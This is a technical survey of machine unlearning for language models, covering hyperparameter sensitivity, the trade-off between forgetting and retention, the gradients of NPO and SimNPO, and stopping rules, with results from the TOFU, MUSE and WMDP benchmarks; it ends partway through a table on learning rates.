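# Hyperparameter sensitivity in machine unlearning and the trade-off between forgetting and retaining

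## What unlearning tries to do and what has to be set by hand

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects its output. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and most early work aimed to meet privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, under which people can ask a company to delete their data even after a model has trained on it. Researchers have since applied unlearning to large language models for other purposes, such as removing the text of copyrighted books or knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon.

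The direct way to remove data is to delete it and retrain the model from scratch. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call this exact unlearning and judge it too expensive for modern language models, especially when requests keep arriving. A company has 30 days to satisfy each deletion request, so it cannot handle two requests made 31 days apart with a single retraining. Researchers therefore mostly work on approximate unlearning, which edits the existing model's weights with a short extra round of training. They still treat the retrained model as the ideal and judge the edited model against it.

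Most approximate methods for language models use two collections of text. The examples in the forget set represent the knowledge to remove, and those in the retain set represent the knowledge and abilities to keep. Utility is how well the edited model performs on everything outside the target. The person running the method must also choose several numbers in advance, such as the learning rate, which are called hyperparameters or settings. A configuration is one complete choice of these settings.

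### Removing examples and removing a concept

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims that are both called "unlearning". Example removal, which they call "untraining", aims for the model that would have resulted from training on the data D without the forget set S. Concept removal, for which they would reserve the word "unlearning", aims for a model trained without any example of the concept, including the many examples in D that are not in S. The forget set is then only a sample, and the forgetting has to extend beyond it. If S contains every example of the concept, the two aims coincide.

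They illustrate the difference between example removal and concept removal with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the training data contains several other circles but few other stars. After perfect example removal, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because it can learn from the remaining circles, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect concept removal, it gets every circle and every star wrong.

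The aim determines how much forgetting is enough. In example removal, the retrained model may still answer some forget-set questions correctly, so an edited model that fails all of them has forgotten too much. Lee and colleagues describe how forgetting too little or too much can also compromise privacy. An outsider can compare the model's loss (its prediction error) on the forget set with its loss on similar text it never saw. Under-unlearning leaves the forget-set loss suspiciously low and over-unlearning makes it abnormally high, and either reveals that the text was in the training data.

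Concept removal rarely has such a reference model, because in practice nobody can list every passage that teaches a subject such as virology. Researchers use a proxy instead, usually accuracy no better than guessing on questions about the concept.

### The benchmarks

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the four tests that recur throughout the literature. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Because the authors are fictitious, a model can't have learned about them before it is fine-tuned on the 4,000 pairs. The task is then to remove what the model learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and keep the rest. The ideal result is a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which takes little computing to produce. The utility score is a harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained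 authors, real authors and general facts, so a collapse in any one of them pulls the whole score down.

MUSE uses real text. Its News part splits BBC articles into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and a retain set of 1.6 million. In its Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set comes from a fan wiki about the series, so the two sets are very closely related in content.

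*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 3,668 questions. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, so Li and colleagues could publish them. Random guessing scores 25%, so a score near that indicates successful removal. Li and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity because they doubted that removing chemistry knowledge would justify the loss of general ability. The method trains on a forget set of research papers and GitHub documents, not on the test questions.

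Researchers who test forgetting with WMDP usually measure utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects. MMLU includes virology and computer security, which are close enough to the unlearning target to show whether related knowledge was damaged.

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) class WMDP as concept removal and place TOFU and MUSE News closer to example removal. They put MUSE Books in between because its memorised passages also form one coherent fictional world. A configuration that works well on TOFU has therefore been shown to work on a different kind of problem from WMDP.

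Extraction strength measures memorisation. It is one minus the smallest fraction of a text that a model needs as a prompt to reproduce the rest exactly, so a model that needs the first 30% scores 0.7. Dorna and colleagues compared twelve measures of forgetting and found extraction strength the most reliable overall.

### The common objective and its settings

Most of the methods in use minimise a sum of two terms:

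L(θ) = F(θ) + λ · R(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L is the total loss that training minimizes. F is the forget loss, computed on the forget set, which falls as the targeted knowledge becomes harder for the model to produce. R is the retain loss, computed on the retain set, which grows as the model gets worse at that text or drifts from its original behaviour on it. The retain weight λ sets how much a unit of R counts relative to a unit of F, so a larger λ favours preserving utility over forgetting.

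Notation varies between papers. Li et al. and Dorna et al. write α for the retain weight. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), a higher λ puts more emphasis on forgetting, the reverse of the convention above, so the same high value can favor forgetting in one paper and retention in another. The same paper reports that for many of its models, neither forgetting nor retention depended much on λ across the range it searched, which is a reason not to assume that results are always sensitive to every hyperparameter.

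Some settings control the shape of the forget loss. Gradient ascent, the oldest method, raises the model's error on the forget set, and gradient difference adds a retain loss to it, but neither has a shape parameter. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a drop-in replacement for gradient ascent, meant to prevent the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. NPO's parameter β controls how far the model may move from its original state. Lee and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 in all their experiments.

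Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, removed the comparison with the original model and called the result SimNPO, which has its own β and a margin. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a higher margin gives stronger forgetting and lower utility, and users often leave it at 0. UNDIAL trains the model on its own earlier predictions after lowering the score of the token to forget, and its β sets the size of that reduction. RMU, from the WMDP project, disturbs the model's internal activations on forget text, and a steering coefficient sets how strongly.

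The learning rate and the number of steps are part of the training procedure in every method. Maini and colleagues ran their four baseline methods at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for five passes through the forget set, and weighted the two terms of gradient difference equally.

The choice of layers matters most for RMU. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which also saves memory, but someone still has to choose the layer.

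The table below shows which of these settings apply to each of five methods and gives the values that Dorna and colleagues searched on TOFU with a 16-layer, one-billion-parameter Llama model. They did not vary the number of steps or the retain data, which also apply to all five methods.

| Method | Retain weight λ | Shape of the forget loss | Layer | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
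| Gradient difference | 1, 2, 5, 10 | none | no separate choice | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| NPO | 1, 2, 5 | β, permitted drift from the original model: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | no separate choice | 1, 2, 5 |
| SimNPO | applies, no values listed | β, steepness of the loss: 3.5, 4.5; margin: 0, 1 | no separate choice | 1, 2, 5 |
| RMU | applies, no values listed | steering coefficient: 1, 10, 100 | 6, 11, 16 | 1, 2, 5 |
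| UNDIAL | 1, 2, 5 | β, cut in the target token's score: 3, 10, 30 | no separate choice | 1, 10, 30 |

The letter β stands for a different quantity in each row, which is why plausible values run from 0.05 to 30. The grids also grow quickly. Just three values each for the learning rate, λ and β give NPO 27 configurations, the same number of trials that Dorna and colleagues allotted to each method.

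The retain data is also a setting, although it is text rather than a number, and benchmark builders disagree about what it should contain. Maini and colleagues expect a good retain set to closely resemble the forget set, because unlearning damages related knowledge first. When they used gradient difference to make a Llama-2 model unlearn 5% of the authors, its answers about the retained authors deteriorated sharply, its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its answers about general facts hardly deteriorated.

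Li and colleagues collected biology and cybersecurity texts to use as retain data, but the early version of their method worked better with general Wikipedia text, since retain data close to the target risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again. With Wikipedia text, the average MMLU score of the smaller of their two models fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores in virology and computer security fell steeply. Retain data close to the target protects related knowledge, but may also protect the target itself. Outside a benchmark, practitioners have to find their own retain set, which Maini and colleagues expect to be a challenge.

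### The trade-off curve

Each configuration produces one edited model with two scores, one for forgetting and one for utility. Maini and colleagues plot the two against each other. An ideal run would increase forgetting without losing utility, but all four methods they tested lost utility as forgetting increased. Running one method with many configurations and keeping the best utility at each level of forgetting gives that method's trade-off curve, also called a Pareto front.

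An example with invented numbers shows how to read it. Suppose a model starts at 70% on hazardous questions, where 25% is chance, and at 60% on a utility test. Three configurations of one method lie on its curve:

| Configuration (all numbers invented) | Hazardous questions | Utility test |
|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 60% | 60% |
| B, middle | 35% | 57% |
| C, aggressive | 26% | 40% |

Moving from A to B lowers hazardous accuracy by 25 points and utility by 3. Moving from B to C lowers hazardous accuracy by only 9 more points and utility by another 17. Most users would want a result near B, but a modest error in one setting could produce A or C instead.

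A disappointing result can therefore have two causes. The method may have a poor curve. For example, if no configuration exceeds 45% utility at 35% hazardous accuracy, tuning cannot produce B. Or the curve may be good, but the user may have chosen a poor point. They may have stopped at A, overshot to C, or picked a configuration below the curve, such as one with 45% hazardous accuracy and 50% utility, which is worse than B on both measures. One run is not enough to distinguish these cases.

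*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, derives a local trade-off between forgetting and retaining from three assumptions about how the scores respond to changes in the weights. One is that the retention penalty grows with the square of the change. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption and that the result holds only under it.

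In the same paper, three of the four learning rates tested for one method left accuracy on the forget set essentially unchanged after eight passes through the data. Anyone who had tried only one of those three would have concluded that the method does not work.

Published comparisons are often harder to interpret. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied three methods to Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in F1, which scores the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Gradient difference lowered F1 by 6.3 points on the forget set and 1.5 on the retain set. NPO lowered it by 22.9 and 15.8 points, respectively. A third method, which keeps the model's predictions on retain text close to the original ones, lowered the forget score by 2.0 points and left the retain score statistically unchanged.

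Gradient difference thus lowered the forget score by about four points for each point of retain score lost, and NPO by about one and a half. NPO may have a worse curve, or, just as plausibly, its settings may have put it further along a curve that steepens for both methods, as between B and C in the invented example. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, all three methods cut the forget score by 21.7 to 26.8 points and the retain score by 11.3 to 24.3, so the mild effect of gradient difference on Llama was not a fixed property of the method.

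Evaluations of SimNPO disagree in the same way. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that SimNPO starkly degraded utility even with a retain loss, but Dorna and colleagues, after their 27 trials, found that it fully preserved utility on TOFU and ranked it first of eight methods. The two evaluations differ in more than tuning, so tuning may not explain the disagreement.

Separating a method's effect from the effect of its tuning requires a search wide enough to trace the trade-off curve between forgetting and retaining. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) added λ to methods that originally lacked it and tried 100 configurations of each method. For gradient difference, the configurations combined two learning rates, five training lengths and ten values of λ. Each configuration was run with five random seeds, for a total of 500 training runs per method.

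## The weight between forgetting and retaining

Users of unlearning methods normally keep the retain weight λ fixed throughout training, but the losses on the forget set and the retain set change by very different amounts as training proceeds. A value of λ that balances the losses at the start becomes much too small once the model has begun to forget, and a value that suits the end of the run can prevent forgetting from starting. The loss formulas show how large this mismatch is.

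### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits equals the predicted probabilities minus the target ones. The target probability of the correct token is 1, so the gradient on its logit is p − 1. The size of this gradient is 1 − p, so training adjusts the logit less as the model's prediction improves.

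Let π(y|x) stand for the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Gradient ascent minimises

F(θ) = mean over the forget set of log π(y|x)

and gradient difference adds the ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set:

L(θ) = mean over the forget set of log π(y|x) + λ · mean over the retain set of −log π(y|x)

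The push on a forget token still has size 1 − p, but in gradient ascent it lowers p instead of raising it. The push therefore grows as unlearning succeeds, whereas in ordinary training it shrinks as the model improves.

Suppose that the model predicts retain tokens with a probability of 0.95, so the retain loss pushes on each with a force of 0.05. The two terms balance when λ equals the forget push divided by the retain push:

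| Probability of forget tokens | Forget push (1 − p) | λ needed for balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 20 |

Setting λ to 2 balances the forget and retain terms at the first step. When the probability of the forget tokens has fallen to 0.01, the forget term is ten times as strong as the weighted retain term. The model's predictions on retain text then get worse, which strengthens the retain term. The two terms balance again once 2 × (1 − p) reaches 0.99, where p is the probability of the retain tokens, which by then has dropped from 0.95 to about 0.5.

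Setting λ to 20 avoids this but leaves the model almost unchanged wherever the retain and forget pushes conflict, because at the start the weighted retain push is 20 × 0.05 = 1 and the forget push is only 0.1.

The example simplifies by comparing pushes on the logits of different texts. In a real model, both terms change the same weights, and how much they conflict depends on how much the forget and retain texts rely on the same weights. The direction of the change is the same either way, because 1 − p grows on the forget set as long as forgetting continues.

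### Why gradient ascent does not stop by itself

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the optimiser can always reduce log p further by making p smaller, and the push stays close to 1 as p shrinks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who introduced NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization*, prove a version of this for logistic regression with fewer forget examples than input dimensions and little overlap between the examples. Under gradient ascent, the distance between the edited weights and the original ones grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO it grows with the logarithm of that number, so taking ten times as many steps adds only a roughly constant amount to the distance.

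A retain loss does not necessarily stop the drift. In a small classification experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined gradient ascent with a retain loss at λ = 1 and trained for 2,000 steps. The model's predictions on the retain data kept moving away from those of a retrained model, as they did without the retain loss. With NPO and the same retain loss, the predictions moved away slowly and then levelled off.

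Language models show the same collapse. On the 5% version of TOFU, Fan and colleagues report in *Simplicity Prevails* that gradient ascent reduced the utility of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.62 to 0.00. Adding the retain loss kept utility at 0.56. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the edited model's answers with the retrained model's. A value of 1 means the test finds no difference, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Gradient ascent scored below 0.00000001 with or without the retain loss.

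Li, Wang and colleagues give an example of a collapsed model's output. After gradient ascent on the 10% version of TOFU, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about the fictitious authors by repeating the word "always" until it reached the output limit, and it did the same when asked where the Acropolis is. The usual measures of forgetting all fell to zero, so on those measures alone the removal would look perfect.

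They also tuned λ for gradient difference, trying seven values from 0.5 to 10. On MUSE News, the tuned method lowered the retain score from 0.56 to 0.46. On MUSE Books, it lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.004, so none of the values tried preserved the model's performance there. They cite earlier work by Wang and others in which the forget term came to dominate the updates in gradient difference, as the arithmetic above suggests. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether a λ above 10 would have worked on Books, because its retain set is so close in content to its forget set.

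### The brake in NPO

NPO compares the model with its own original state. Let r be the probability the model now gives to an answer divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, so that r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The forget loss is

F(θ) = mean over the forget set of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

This loss can't go below zero, which it approaches as r approaches zero.

The gradient shows how the loss slows forgetting down. The original model does not change during the run, so a small change in log π(y|x) changes log r by the same amount and changes r^β by β · r^β times that amount. Dividing by 1 + r^β, as the derivative of the logarithm requires, and multiplying by 2/β gives

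gradient of F = mean over the forget set of [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] · gradient of log π(y|x)

The second part is the gradient used in gradient ascent, so NPO is gradient ascent with a separate factor scaling each answer's gradient. This factor equals 1 when r is 1 and approaches 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than it was, which slows further unlearning of that answer. When β is close to zero, r^β and the factor both stay close to 1, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

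The factor shrinks sooner for longer answers because r is a ratio of probabilities for the whole answer. If β = 0.1, a common choice, and every token in an answer has become ten times less likely, then for a two-token answer r is 0.01, r^0.1 is about 0.63, and the factor is about 0.77. For a twenty-token answer, r is 10⁻²⁰, r^0.1 is 0.01, and the factor is about 0.02. The short answer therefore still gets about three quarters of the full gradient and the long one almost none, even though the model has forgotten both equally well per token.

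What matters is β multiplied by the number of tokens. A two-token answer would need β = 1 to get the brake that a twenty-token answer gets at 0.1. The next table gives the factor for other choices, again after every token has become ten times less likely:

| β | Two-token answer | Twenty-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | practically 0 |

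Researchers have used values across this whole range. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) runs NPO at β = 0.9 on models that handle images and text, and attributes that value to the original NPO paper and an earlier benchmark. Dorna and colleagues point out that the TOFU and MUSE codebases implement NPO with different formulas, so the same β may not have the same effect in both.

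The brake changes the λ that would keep the objective balanced, and it does so differently for each answer. Suppose that all forget tokens start at 0.9, retain tokens stay at 0.95 and β is 0.1. Multiplying the forget push by NPO's factor gives these values:

| Probability of forget tokens | Gradient ascent | NPO, two-token answer | NPO, twenty-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (start) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
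| 0.45 | 11 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.09 | 18 | 14 | 0.4 |

NPO hardly differs from gradient ascent for the short answer at these probabilities. For the long answer, the balancing λ first rises and then drops below its starting value. When a forget set mixes short and long answers, no single λ balances forgetting and retaining for all of them, even at one moment of the run.

NPO's factor also has no effect at the start of training, because every answer begins with r = 1 and a factor of 1. The first updates are therefore the same as in gradient ascent. On the 5% version of TOFU, Fan and colleagues found that most factors were still close to 1 after the first pass through the data. NPO lost more utility in these early passes than their own method, SimNPO. Smaller factors later in training can stop further damage, but they do not repair the damage already done.

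### How SimNPO handles length

Fan and colleagues split the same TOFU forget set by answer length and found that NPO did worse on the shorter half, with a forget quality of 0.58 against 0.81 on the longer half. In the worked example, the long answer loses its push while the short answer keeps most of its own. But a long answer also starts with a larger total push, because the gradient of log π(y|x) is a sum over the answer's tokens, so it reaches a given level of forgetting sooner. In a rough calculation that assumes a small β, they estimate that the number of steps NPO needs is inversely proportional to the length of the answer. A twenty-token answer would then take about a tenth as many steps as a two-token one, and a run can end before the short answers reach the same level of forgetting.

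They also tested how NPO handles answers that the model knows to different degrees. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set and half of the forget set, so that it memorised that half and barely knew the rest. They then tried to remove both halves. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the other, and utility fell from 0.62 to 0.49. A well-memorised answer starts from a high probability, which has to drop a long way before the answer becomes unlikely. Because r measures the drop from that starting point, NPO starts to slow the forgetting while the answer is still fairly likely.

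SimNPO works instead with an average over the answer's tokens. If |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and q = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) is their geometric mean probability, the loss is

F(θ) = mean over the forget set of (2/β) · log(1 + e^γ · q^β)

This is the NPO loss with q in place of r and an additional margin γ. The same derivation gives the factor on the gradient of log π(y|x):

[2e^γ · q^β / (1 + e^γ · q^β)] · 1/|y|

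Dividing by |y| turns the sum over tokens into an average, so a long answer no longer starts with a larger push. The part in brackets depends only on the average token probability, regardless of the answer's length. With β = 3.5 and γ = 0, it is 0.82 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.0004 when it has fallen to 0.09. If the average is only 0.3 at the outset, the value starts at 0.03. Answers the model has barely learned therefore get little push from the first step, and training concentrates on the memorised ones.

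On the half-memorised forget set, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.70 on both halves and kept utility at 0.57. On the standard 5% task, it scored 0.99 for forget quality and 0.58 for utility, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. Most of its gain over NPO on that task was therefore in how closely the model resembled a retrained one on the forget set, and very little was in utility.

Fan and colleagues also compared the methods on artificial data, for which they could compute the correct probabilities exactly. They trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences that jump at random between a few states. The sequences to be forgotten had either 20 or 5 steps. When the short sequences were forgotten as thoroughly as in a retrained model, NPO reduced performance on the retain sequences more than SimNPO did.

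Because β now acts on a typical token probability, it is usually set between 2 and 4.5, compared with 0.1 in NPO. The margin γ delays the point at which the forget updates slow down. With β = 3.5 and an average token probability of 0.45, raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the part in brackets from 0.12 to 0.28. Fan and colleagues tried combinations of β and γ on the 5% task and found that forget quality dropped towards zero when β was too small or γ too large. At every β, a larger γ lowered utility and γ = 0 gave the best balance. A user can reasonably leave γ at 0 and tune only β, at least on TOFU.

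SimNPO still needs λ, because Fan and colleagues combine its forget loss with a retain loss, as in the common objective. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as working without an explicit retain objective, which amounts to setting λ to 0. Results reported for "SimNPO" in different papers can therefore come from minimising different objectives.

Li, Wang and colleagues had much less success with SimNPO. They searched five values of β from 2 to 4.5 and four small offsets. On the 10% version of TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, SimNPO kept utility at 0.72 but scored only 0.18 for forgetting, while NPO scored 0.57, the same as the retrained model. A brake that comes on as early as the one calculated above could keep the model from forgetting most of the target, but the difference might also come from λ, for which they list no values with SimNPO.

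The same researchers tested weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term in the loss by p^α, where p is the token's probability. Tokens that are already unlikely therefore count for less, and because each token is weighted separately, the length of the answer doesn't affect the weights. The user has to choose α, and the researchers searched values from 0.05 to 7. On the test where NPO scored 0.63 for forgetting and utility combined, weighted gradient ascent scored 0.52.

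### What happens when the weights change

Zhang and colleagues ran NPO on the 10% version of TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat and raised the retain weight λ from 0 to 5. Utility increased throughout, as expected, but forget quality also increased until λ reached 2 and fell only after that. Someone who set λ below 2 to get stronger forgetting would therefore have got a lower forget quality than at λ = 2.

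They suggest this happens because the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it. A retrained model also answers questions about an unknown author in fluent sentences with the wrong details, and forget quality is higher when the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. If so, the result depends on how one measures forgetting. A test such as WMDP, which counts only whether the model picks the right option, gives no credit for a fluent wrong answer and might not show the same rise.

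They attribute the later fall to the shrinking share of the NPO term. They trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts its step size so that multiplying the whole loss by a constant makes no difference. This means that only the ratio between the two terms matters. The forget term has half of the total weight at λ = 1 and a sixth at λ = 5. Raising λ therefore also slows forgetting, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the learning rate and the number of steps.

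Larger forget sets required larger weights (λ) on the retain loss. When the model had to forget half of the TOFU authors, NPO with its usual retain loss reached a forget quality of only about 0.001. Raising λ to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. When the model had to forget 90% of the authors, λ = 12 pushed both measures past the same values. The forget loss, the model and the style of the data stayed the same, and only the share of authors to forget changed.

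Li, Wang and colleagues swept two other weights, inside the forget loss, which they introduced to fix a weakness that NPO shares with gradient ascent. Probabilities must add up to one, so making one wording less likely makes others more likely, mostly close paraphrases. In one of their examples, a fictitious author writes in English "to reach a global audience". NPO reduced the probability score of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the edited model then output, "She mainly writes in English." The ratio r covers only the original wording, so NPO can slow its updates while the model still outputs the fact.

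Their first remedy works on single tokens. At each position, it divides the forgetting pressure between the correct token and the k tokens to which the model currently gives the highest probability, with a weight λ_BST setting the share for those k tokens. The second remedy works on whole answers. It has the model generate N confident answers to each forget question and adds them to the forget set with a weight λ_BSS.

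They ran the sweep on the 10% version of TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B and judged each configuration by the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores. The original model scores 0.02 and the retrained model scores 0.65.

| Setting | Values searched | Effect on the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| λ_BST | 0.1 to 0.6 | large; best at 0.2, with a clear drop on either side |
| k | 5 to 50 | slight |
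| λ_BSS | 0.2 to 0.8 | large; best at 0.6 |
| N | 1 to 5 | clear gains from 1 to 3, little afterwards |

The token method peaked at 0.63, with λ_BST = 0.2 and k = 10. Setting λ_BST to 0 reduces it to gradient difference, which scored 0.50 on the same task, so this weight accounts for the 0.13 difference. Changing k tenfold barely changed the score.

For the method with whole answers, they report a best score of 0.65 at N = 10, but also say they stopped the search at 5 because larger values did not fit in the memory of one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The version they adopted, with N = 4, scored 0.64. Setting λ_BSS to 0 reduces this method to the token method, which scored 0.63. The best λ_BSS therefore adds very little here, and the large variation they describe must come mainly from values that lower the score.

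Settings that weigh one loss against another mattered most in this sweep, and settings that are counts mattered least. This is consistent with the arithmetic for λ, but the evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and the sweep did not include the retain weight. The published algorithm adds the retain loss to the new forget loss with a weight of 1.

Li, Wang and colleagues searched four values of β and three of λ for NPO, which also scored 0.63 on this task. Changing λ_BST therefore affected the score more than switching from a tuned NPO to either new method. On the 5% version, the new methods led more clearly, scoring 0.58 and 0.60 against 0.53 for NPO. The researchers list sensitivity to their own methods' weights as a limitation and expect users to retune them for each dataset and model.

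## Learning rate, number of steps and when to stop

The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far training moves the weights from their original values, so they shift the balance between forgetting and retaining even when λ is fixed. If the weights move too little, the model keeps what it was meant to forget, but moving them too far damages its other capabilities. Gradient ascent does not converge and NPO only slows down, so the choice of when to stop also determines how much utility the model loses.

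### How far the weights move

AdamW, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can therefore shift a weight by about 0.001, or less if its gradient changes sign. A tenfold increase in either the learning rate or the number of steps raises that limit to 0.01. Two runs that minimise the same objective with the same λ can thus produce very different models if they differ in learning rate or number of steps.

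The trade-off result in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* shows how the cost could grow with this distance. If an update moves the weights by a distance d, then under the paper's assumptions the retained knowledge score falls by at least

(μ/2) · d² − ε₀ · d

Here μ measures how strongly a change in the weights harms retained knowledge, and ε₀ limits how quickly that knowledge could still improve from the starting point. If the target score can change by at most K per unit of distance the weights move, lowering it by γ requires a distance of at least γ/K. If these assumptions hold and ε₀ is close to zero, a run that moves the weights twice as far as necessary roughly quadruples the minimum harm to retained knowledge.

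### Why the training loss is a poor guide

*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a falling training loss means a better model in unlearning, as it usually does in ordinary training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B to forget 10% of the TOFU authors in several runs with different random seeds and learning rates. They computed the training loss and two test scores across a two-dimensional slice of weight space containing the original model and the unlearned ones. As the weights moved further from the original model, the training loss kept changing in the same direction, while the test scores first improved and then worsened.

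Both test scores were versions of the deviation score, which combines forgetting and retention:

deviation score = 100 · √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

"Forget" and "retain" are the results of the same measure on the forget set and the retain set. Yang and colleagues used extraction strength for one version and ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, for the other. Lower deviation scores are better. A model that reproduces everything perfectly scores 100 because it has forgotten nothing, and a model that can't reproduce anything also scores 100 because it has retained nothing.

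In their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 5% version of TOFU, for example, weighted gradient ascent after tuning had an extraction strength of 0.0901 on the forget set and 0.8540 on the retain set. The retain value is 0.1460 below 1, so the deviation score is 100 × √(0.0901² + 0.1460²) = 17.2. Gradient difference removed the target completely, with a forget value of 0, but its retain value was only 0.3477. Its deviation score was 65.2, almost four times as high.

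Further training can still lower the loss of such a model. With gradient difference at λ = 1 and one token in each set, lowering the forget token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the forget loss by 4.6, although the model was already very unlikely to produce that token. If the retain token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.01 at the same time, the retain loss rises by only 4.55. The total loss therefore falls even though the model has lost the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

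Yang and colleagues explain the rise and fall in test performance with a local approximation. They treat the squared deviation score as a parabola along the straight line from the original model to an unlearned one. If the training update goes past the bottom of this parabola, the score improves until the bottom and then worsens. For example, if the bottom lies 60% of the way along the line, the finished model has (0.4/0.6)², or about 44%, of the original model's excess over the minimum, because the excess grows with the square of the distance from the bottom. A user who compares only the first and last models would see a clear improvement and miss the better model in between.

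The researchers assume the parabola and expect it to fail for collapsed models. Training also doesn't follow a slice through weight space, so the experiment doesn't identify the step at which a particular run should have ended. However, they found the same mismatch with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and with NPO and weighted gradient ascent, where small differences in training loss accompanied rapid changes in test performance. Users therefore cannot rely on training loss to decide when to stop and have to test forgetting and retention directly. The researchers use this finding to motivate merging the weights of several runs instead of tuning repeatedly.

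### Stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the length of the run in advance. Yang and colleagues train for 10 epochs on TOFU and for 125 steps on WMDP. A fixed length is easy to reproduce, but the right length depends on the learning rate, so changing one without adjusting the other can give a bad result.

Another rule is to save the model at regular intervals and keep the best version. On MUSE, Yang and colleagues save the model after each of 10 passes and select the final result from these versions. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* scores the model after every pass by subtracting its average forget score from its average retain score, and keeps the version with the largest difference. The averages cover three kinds of question, each with and without an image. The same configuration can therefore stop after a different number of passes on each subset of the benchmark.

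That benchmark has only five training images per concept, so the researchers calculate the stopping score on the training examples. This keeps the test data out of the decision about when to stop, but a model can overfit the training examples and appear to have forgotten more than it has. They recommend using a separate validation set when there is enough data.

The choice of score can change the stopping point. Suppose a model has a retain score of 0.95 and a forget score of 0.35 after three passes, and a retain score of 0.75 and a forget score of 0.20 after six. The difference between the scores falls from 0.60 to 0.55, so the earlier model is better under the subtraction rule. But the later model has the better deviation score (32.0 rather than 35.4), because squaring penalises one large failure more than two moderate ones.

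The learning-rate schedule also affects how to interpret a model saved partway through a run. Many runs reduce the learning rate linearly to zero, so most of the movement happens early. Ignoring any warm-up, the learning rates in the first half of such a run add up to three quarters of the total. Stopping halfway therefore reduces the maximum distance the weights can move by only a quarter. The result also differs from that of a run planned at half the length, which would have lowered its learning rate sooner. With a constant rate, which Yang and colleagues used on MUSE, the first half accounts for half of the total.

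Frequent testing adds little time on TOFU. One gradient-difference run with Llama-3.2-1B took 10.45 minutes, and measuring extraction strength took three seconds. Measuring it after each of ten passes would add about half a minute. A full evaluation took 2.67 minutes.

MUSE has no comparable quick score. For gradient difference on MUSE Books, the reported totals imply about 90 GPU-minutes per training run and 8 per evaluation, so evaluating all ten saved checkpoints would take nearly as much GPU time as the training run itself. A user with limited compute might test fewer checkpoints, at the risk of missing the best one.

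### Learning rates that are too low

Testing every pass cannot rescue a run whose learning rate is too low for any forgetting to happen. The sweep in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* in which only one of four learning rates worked used IDK, a method that trains the model to answer forget questions with a statement that it doesn't know. The researchers applied IDK to the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B to remove its knowledge of certain fruits, and measured accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions with images:

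| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after eight passes |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | essentially unchanged |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | essentially unchanged |
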